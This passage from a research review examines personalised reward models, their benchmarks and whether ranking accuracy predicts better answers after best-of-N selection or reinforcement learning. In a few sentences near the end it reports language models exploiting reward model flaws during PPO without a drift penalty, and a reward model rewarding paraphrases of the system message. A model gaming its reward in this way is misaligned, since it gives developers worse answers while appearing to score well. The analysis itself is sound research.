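Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, turned these ratings into a benchmark called PersonalRewardBench. (Personalized RewardBench, from 2026, is a different benchmark.) They added data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. Then they filtered both sources in three steps, keeping

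1. users with at least five comparisons,
2. requests that GPT-4o mini rated as suitable for personalisation, and
3. pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed strongly.

They also dropped PRISM pairs whose ratings differed by less than 10%. This left 16,705 pairs from 723 PRISM users and 1,338 pairs from 131 Chatbot Arena users.

The third filter makes low scores likely, because judges disagree both about pairs that depend on taste and about pairs where neither answer is clearly better and the user's choice was close to random. An accuracy of 60% here is therefore not comparable with 60% on RPR or RMGAP, where the stated preference determines the label.

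SynthesizeMe, the method in the paper's title, uses users' past choices rather than what they wrote. A language model predicts which answer a user preferred in past pairs and explains why. The method keeps the explanations that led to correct predictions, condenses them into a short description of the user (a persona), and adds a few informative past choices. An LLM judge then uses the persona and these choices to compare new answers.

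Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge whether personas inferred from participants' choices strongly matched the participants' own written statements of their preferences. With personas from the largest model, it found a match for 56.1% of personas paired with the same person's statement and for roughly 46% to 47% of random pairings. The personas therefore matched the right person's statement only slightly more often than a random one. The personas may be poor, the statements may be too alike to tell apart, or people may not choose as they say they will.

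### P-GenRM

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does use the written statements. It trains a language model to write out an evaluation before scoring an answer. The first training stage uses a prompt with the user's stated response style and examples of past choices, including how much each attribute mattered to the user. The model describes the user, derives weighted criteria for the current request and scores each answer against those criteria.

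In the second stage, the model receives only past choices. It gets a reward for scoring the chosen answer higher, and a further reward if its evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. The third stage adds harder pairs. The table compares P-GenRM with other methods, all based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge, nothing about the user | 52.0% | 56.4% |
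| Judge, past choices | 56.2% | 58.5% |
| Judge, SynthesizeMe prompt | 54.7% | 61.1% |
| Judge, P-GenRM's first-stage prompt | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| Ordinary scalar reward model, fine-tuned on these sources | 63.3% | 67.2% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% | 72.7% |
| P-GenRM, combining 24 evaluations | 68.1% | 75.9% |

For the last row, P-GenRM evaluates each answer 16 times for the user and 8 times using the preferences of similar users.

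The ordinary reward model is given no information about the individual user, yet it scores higher than every judge in the table. Evidently, most of what these models can predict about people's choices comes from tastes that users share. On PRISM, P-GenRM scores two points higher than the ordinary reward model, or about five points higher with the extra evaluations.

### How much does the statement contribute?

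The first-stage prompt beats past choices alone by 2.1 points on PRISM, but it adds more than the user's statement. It also includes the attribute ratings and tells the judge to work out weighted criteria. The Chatbot Arena column suggests that these instructions account for much of the gain. The gain there is larger, at 3.7 points, even though Chatbot Arena has no written statements from its users and a model would have to infer any stated style from past choices.

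P-GenRM's own scores are even weaker evidence about the effect of the stated preferences. Zhang and colleagues describe these preferences as supervision for training, not something the finished model depends on, and their formula for the extra evaluations includes only past choices. The model may have scored 65.3% without reading the statement during the test.

Two experiments come close to isolating the effect of stated preferences. In one, Zhang and colleagues took a version without the third stage and removed the training reward for covering stated preferences. Accuracy on PRISM fell from 63.8% to 62.7%, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the drop could be due to chance.

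The other experiment used OpenAI's o3 as a judge on 15% of the PRISM data. Accuracy was 62.4% with no information about the user and 64.2% with the written statement. But the printed prompt for the second condition also contains the user's past choices, so the 1.8-point gain may not be due to the statement. With demographic details such as age, job and religion instead of the statement, accuracy was 63.3%. If that prompt also included past choices, as its printed version does, the statement raised accuracy by only 0.9 points more than the demographic details did.

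The statement's effect is therefore unknown, though nothing here suggests it is large. A test to isolate it would score the same pairs with no user information, with the statement only, with past choices only and with both. It should also try another participant's statement, because a judge may do better just from being reminded to value facts and clarity.

### Two explanations for low accuracy

When a reward model reads someone's statement and fails to predict their choice, either the model didn't follow the statement or the person didn't. Let $m$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model picks the answer that the statement favours, and $c$ the share on which the person does. If the two depart from the statement independently, they agree with each other on a share

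$$A = mc + (1-m)(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2A - 1 = (2m-1)(2c-1).$$

An accuracy of 65% could come from a perfect reward model and a person who follows their own statement 65% of the time, from a reward model that is right 65% of the time and a perfectly consistent person, or from rates of 90% for the reward model and 69% for the person. The accuracy alone doesn't show which case applies. Better training would help if $m$ is low, but if $c$ is low, a reward model that follows the statement more faithfully might not predict choices any better.

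Independence is also doubtful, because if the reward model and the person both like longer answers, they will often agree even when both ignore the statement. A statement may also favour neither answer. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the importance ratings in the survey and the reasons people later gave for their choices. They point out that someone may care about safety but never raise a subject where it matters, or may find none of the answers safe.

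*Drift* (2025), a paper on personalising models as they generate text, used PRISM only as a qualitative benchmark in its preference modelling experiments, partly because people's profiles may not match the preferences behind their ratings.

### Do people agree with themselves?

Some reward model error is unavoidable because people don't always make the same choice twice, and repeat judgments show how much. PRISM has no repeat judgments, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small set. Participants compared two answers to each of several questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

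This limits what a reward model can achieve on such pairs. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability $p$ each time, independently. They repeat their choice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

For this to equal 68%, $p$ must be 80%, so a reward model that always picked the usual favourite would score 80%. The limit is lower if people are firm about some pairs and undecided about others. If they always chose the same answer on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree with themselves 68% of the time, but the highest possible accuracy would be 68%.

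These limits are rough because they come from only ten people and 75 pairs. Participants could answer "about the same", and counting a switch to that option as a disagreement may exaggerate how often they changed their minds. The limit for PersonalRewardBench could be quite different, since its filters remove the closest PRISM ratings but favour pairs on which the judges disagree.

People's stated preferences seem to be more stable than their choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although 47% edited it, mostly lightly.

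The returning participants also talked to four new models, rated them on a slider and ranked them. They ranked their highest-rated model first in 68.8% of trials, against 25% by chance. Over the whole ranking, the correlation between ratings and ranks was 0.57, or agreement on about 79% of pairs if ties are ignored. GPT-4o ranked the same conversations using each person's written statement, values and demographics, with a correlation of 0.22, or agreement on about 61% of pairs.

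This gap shows that people's judgements were consistent in ways that GPT-4o missed, at least within a single session. GPT-4o may still have followed the stated preferences, because people can consistently choose something other than what they ask for. If someone asks for brief answers but reliably prefers long ones, a judge that takes the request literally will get every such choice wrong.

Separating the two explanations would require participants to label each pair twice, once for the answer they prefer and once for the answer that better fits what they wrote. The second label would give $m$ for the reward model, and comparing the two labels would give $c$. Neither PRISM nor PRISM-X collected the second label. PRISM-X did ask which first answer felt most personalised, and this matched the preferred answer in 79% of trials. But participants weren't judging the answers against their statements,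 and an answer may have felt more personal because they liked it.

### What people reward in practice

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the importance ratings that 1,396 PRISM participants gave in a survey with the scores they gave to 29,347 opening answers. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100 on average, and those with one standard deviation more lists and headings scored 1.9 points higher. The survey had not asked about either feature.

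Whether people followed their priorities depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the attributes. They first used features of the text, such as varied vocabulary as a sign of creativity. On average, people who rated an attribute as more important gave hardly any more weight to the matching feature (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). The researchers then used other participants' opinions of which models were creative, factual and so on. With this measure, stated priorities predicted the scores, with an effect of about 0.9 points. People seem to reward what they say they value, but word counts and vocabulary measures may not capture what they mean by it.

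A reward model that identifies "creative" responses by surface features could make the same mistake. Some of the apparent gap between users' statements and their choices would then come from the model misinterpreting the statements.

Requests about length were more informative than these abstract priorities. Chen and colleagues looked for requests for shorter or longer answers in the comments participants wrote after each conversation. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, by an estimated 3.5 points for someone who had asked every time. The average weight was 5.6 points, which suggests that even this person would still favor longer answers somewhat. A reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would therefore follow this person's request but often mispredict their choices.

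People made the written requests after seeing real answers, whereas they wrote PRISM's opening statements beforehand. The requests are also rare. The researchers' rules detected requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, though the rules miss many indirect requests.

Chen and colleagues found that information about a person barely helped predict that person's choices in held-out conversations. The most useful personal information raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of the preferences people share raised it by 1.11. People differed consistently in how strongly they favored longer responses, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate those differences well.

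## Whether higher benchmark scores lead to better answers

The benchmarks described so far test how well a reward model ranks existing answers. Developers use reward models to improve a language model's answers, so ranking accuracy matters to them only if it leads to better answers. Zhou and Li leave this question open for RMGAP. They didn't train any language models with the reward models they tested, and they cite earlier work suggesting that benchmark gains may not carry over to training.

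### Selection is easier to predict than training

The largest study of the link between benchmark scores and better answers concerns general quality. Malik and colleagues had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 answers to each question from seven existing tests, which included maths, coding, factual questions and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per question. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of their chosen answers across the seven tests. The correlation was lower for IFEval, which tests whether answers follow checkable instructions and is the closest of the seven to testing stated preferences.

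Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and 60.3 when trained directly on preference data without a separate reward model. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised its average to about 60.3 too, so a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark had little effect on the language model's average.

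Some reward models with top benchmark scores did much worse when used to train a language model. Developers had built these reward models from a different language model than the one being trained, or had trained them on different prompts. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to this mismatch.

Best-of-N selection closely resembles the benchmark, because in both the reward model picks from finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the language model may start writing answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. A reward model that has the same origin and training prompts as the language model is more likely to score such answers sensibly.

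Malik and colleagues cite research showing that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary across a language model's answers. If a reward model scores two answers 2.01 and 2.00, it may have ranked them correctly, but the language model gets only a weak training signal to prefer the better one.

### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the link between benchmark scores and the quality of answers to individual users in *Personalized RewardBench*. They took 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from LaMP-QA, a dataset that includes each user's earlier questions. Each question comes from a different user and has a rubric of about five points that the user wants the answer to address.

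Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers in each pair. For the preferred answer, it received the question, the user's history and the rubric. For the rejected one, it was told to avoid the points in the rubric. In one example, the rubric includes communication with a supervisor. The preferred answer encourages the user to have a structured conversation, while the rejected answer covers only technical matters. This preference is about content, whereas those in most of the other benchmarks are about tone or length.

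Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and rated every answer from 1 to 5. Answers they found unsatisfactory went back for rewriting. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subjects.

| Measure | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Factuality | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
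| Fit with the user's rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The preferred answers score higher on every general measure, by up to 0.67 points for helpfulness on society questions. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two answers are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the user. The rubric ratings differ far more than the general ones.

By default, the reward model receives no information about the user, so Gemini-3-Flash reached the best accuracy, 75.94% on lifestyle questions, without that context. If the preferred and rejected answers were swapped, the same ranking would score only about 24%. Ma and colleagues attribute the 75.94% to an overlap between what individual users want and what most people want. When they gave Gemini-3-Flash the rubric and the user's history, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

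Giving ordinary reward models only a user's past questions made them less accurate. When a separate model first turned those questions into a predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level with no user information. Reward models evidently use written criteria better than a list of past questions, even when another model guessed the criteria.

### A correlation based on six reward models

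Ma and colleagues tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores lead to better answers, using six scalar reward models with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. In best-of-N selection, each reward model selected one of 16 answers. In PPO training, each reward model was used to train a separate copy of the language model. A larger Qwen model then graded the answers against the users' rubrics. The table shows averages over the three subjects.

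| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Grade, best of 16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a language model. Spearman's rank correlation between this accuracy and the final grade was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for PRISM and Chatbot Arena, the two parts of the earlier PersonalRewardBench. The average grade without a reward model was 0.136.

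Six reward models are too few to support that claim. If the two rankings were unrelated, their correlation would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, but this makes each accuracy precise without adding reward models to the comparison.

The result also depends heavily on InternLM2-1.8B, which has the lowest accuracy but ranks second in both uses. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9. Removing a model after seeing the results isn't a fair test, but the size of the change shows that six models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

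Another of the paper's measures, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), is 0.92 for best-of-N, compared with 0.66 and 0.70 for the two parts of PersonalRewardBench. NDCG gives most of the credit for placing the best models near the top. With Ma and colleagues' formula and six models, any ranking that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, and a random ranking averages 0.70. The 0.92 is therefore mostly due to correctly ranking InternLM2-7B first, which a random ranking would do one time in six.

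The new benchmark also had an advantage over the earlier one, because the final grades came from the same questions and rubrics as the new benchmark's pairs. The PPO results may not hold under normal training. Developers usually penalise a language model for drifting far from its original behaviour, but Ma and colleagues set this penalty to zero. That makes it easier for the language model to find answers that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. After training with InternLM2-20B, the grade on society questions fell from 0.138 to 0.009.

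### Policy accuracy

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a personalised reward model. They consider it too expensive to train a language model for every user and too slow to write many answers and pick one, so they study reward-guided decoding, which *ARGS* (2024) introduced. Like SyRuP, this method steers an answer while it is being written. It adds a weighted reward to the language model's own score for each likely next token and selects the token with the highest total.

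To measure whether this combined score favours the right answers, Rezk and colleagues define policy accuracy. ("Policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for the model that acts, here the language model.) For a request $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, the score is

$$s(x,y) = \sum_t \left[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the next token given the text so far, $r$ is the reward for that token, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the reward. Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher $s$.

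A reward model can rank a pair correctly and still fail this test. Suppose the language model's log-probabilities add up to −40 for the preferred answer and −35 for the rejected one, and their rewards add up to 6 and 3. Multiplying the rewards by $\lambda = 1$ and adding the log-probabilities gives −34 and −32, so the rejected answer has the higher total. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 gives −28 and −29, so the preferred answer then has the higher total.

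Rezk and colleagues compared several methods that learn a user's tastes from past choices. The table shows some of their results on TLDR, a set of summaries with two style preferences. The policy accuracies are for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Method | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| LoRE, personalised | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU, personalised | 76.8% | 55.1% |
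| One reward model for all users | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL, personalised | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| GenARM, not personalised | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Language model alone | – | 64.6% |

Only LoRE improved on the language model alone. Across all the methods and three sizes of language model, Kendall's correlation between ranking accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. This means that, ignoring ties, the two measures put a pair of methods in the same order only 54% to 66% of the time.

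On PRISM, the correlation was between 0.17 and 0.29. It may be this weak partly by chance, because Rezk and colleagues used only one test pair from each of 139 users. The policy accuracies all lie between 56% and 66%, and each has a standard error of about four percentage points. Much of the ranking of methods could therefore be noise, which tends to hide any real link. Each dataset also has only eight methods with both scores.

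Policy accuracy still measures how a method ranks existing answers, so Rezk and colleagues built another dataset, Pref-LaMP, to test what the language model writes. For each research paper abstract in the dataset, the preferred answer is the author's real title, and the rejected answer is the title of a similar paper. The researchers had language models write new titles and measured how many words these shared with the real ones. Ranking accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with this overlap, from −0.11 to −0.15.

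With a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, three reward models with ranking accuracies of 65.6%, 67.3% and 85.0% all produced the same average word overlap, 45.47 out of 100. The other two similarity measures were also almost identical. This result may have more to do with the weight of the reward than with ranking accuracy. The rewards may have been too small to change which token was chosen at most steps, so the language model wrote nearly the same titles each time. Word overlap is also a crude measure of quality, since a paper can have many good titles.

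Pref-LaMP reveals a problem with using a reward model to assess its own influence. The reward model trained on all users' choices scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones in 99.9% of cases. But with the largest language model, its guidance raised the actual overlap only from 45.5 to 46.0. Showing that language model relevant examples of the user's past choices, with no reward model, raised the overlap to 48.9.

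### How far the two studies disagree

Ma and colleagues and Rezk and colleagues have similar figures but draw different conclusions. Kendall's correlation for the six reward models in Personalized RewardBench works out to 0.20 for best-of-N and 0.33 for PPO, about the same as the 0.08 to 0.31 on TLDR that Rezk and colleagues call a crisis. Ma and colleagues compare their result with an earlier benchmark that did worse, whereas Rezk and colleagues ask whether a developer could rely on ranking accuracy to choose a method. Correlations this low, from so few models, give a developer little basis for that choice.

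Even if both studies had clear results, they could both be right, because they apply the reward differently. Best-of-N selection scores only complete answers, as ranking tests do. Reward-guided decoding needs useful scores for unfinished text. If a user wants a two-sentence answer, for example, the first sentence of a long answer may look like the first sentence of a short one. A reward model could reliably choose the short answer once both are complete, yet give the language model no useful guidance at the start.

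The studies also differ in what information the reward model has about the user. Rezk and colleagues' personalised models have to learn tastes from past choices and may learn them wrongly. Ma and colleagues' reward models normally receive no user information, so their results mostly concern how well general judgements of quality serve individual users. Neither study tests whether higher benchmark scores lead to better answers when the reward model is given a preference in the user's own words.

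Findings about learned or inferred preferences may not hold for preferences stated in writing. A statement such as "keep it short" removes much of the guesswork about what the user wants, which could make ranking accuracy a better guide to answer quality. But scoring unfinished text is still difficult, and training may still lead the language model to exploit the reward model's flaws.

### Evidence from written instructions

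*IF-RewardBench* directly measures the link between benchmark scores and answer quality for written instructions. The researchers collected 300 new instructions from an online chat platform and had one of 16 language models write eight answers to each. Annotators marked which constraints each answer met. Fifteen judges, including three scalar reward models, then each picked the best answer to every instruction, and were scored by the share of constraints their picks met.

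In the published scores for judges that compared whole answers without a checklist, the rank correlation between a judge's benchmark result and the quality of the answers it chose is 0.95. For three earlier instruction-following benchmarks, including the precise instruction subset of RewardBench 2, the correlation is between 0.74 and 0.81. The judge results are much stronger evidence than the results from six reward models, but general ability probably explains part of the correlation, since more capable language models tend to do better both on the benchmark and at choosing answers.

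The practical gains were modest. Llama-3.1-8B, whose benchmark correlation was zero, chose answers that met 79.6% of the constraints, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5-mini, the best judge. The three scalar reward models ranked in the same order on both tests, but their results ranged only from 79.8% to 81.7%. Neither the benchmark nor the new instructions test whether a stated preference can overturn a judge's default ranking.

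Other work on written preferences doesn't measure the link between benchmark scores and answer quality in this way. JANUS-RM's small gains in best-of-64 selection come from a single reward model, and Zhang and colleagues' PRISM result for P-GenRM is a ranking accuracy.

The evidence is thinnest for reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues trained language models with rewards based on their six written preferences but didn't report the reward model's ranking accuracy. JANUS-RM shows how a reward model can rank responses well but work poorly in reinforcement learning. Early on, it rewarded paraphrases of the system message, which caused trouble in reinforcement learning but would have helped it rank Lee and colleagues' pairs.
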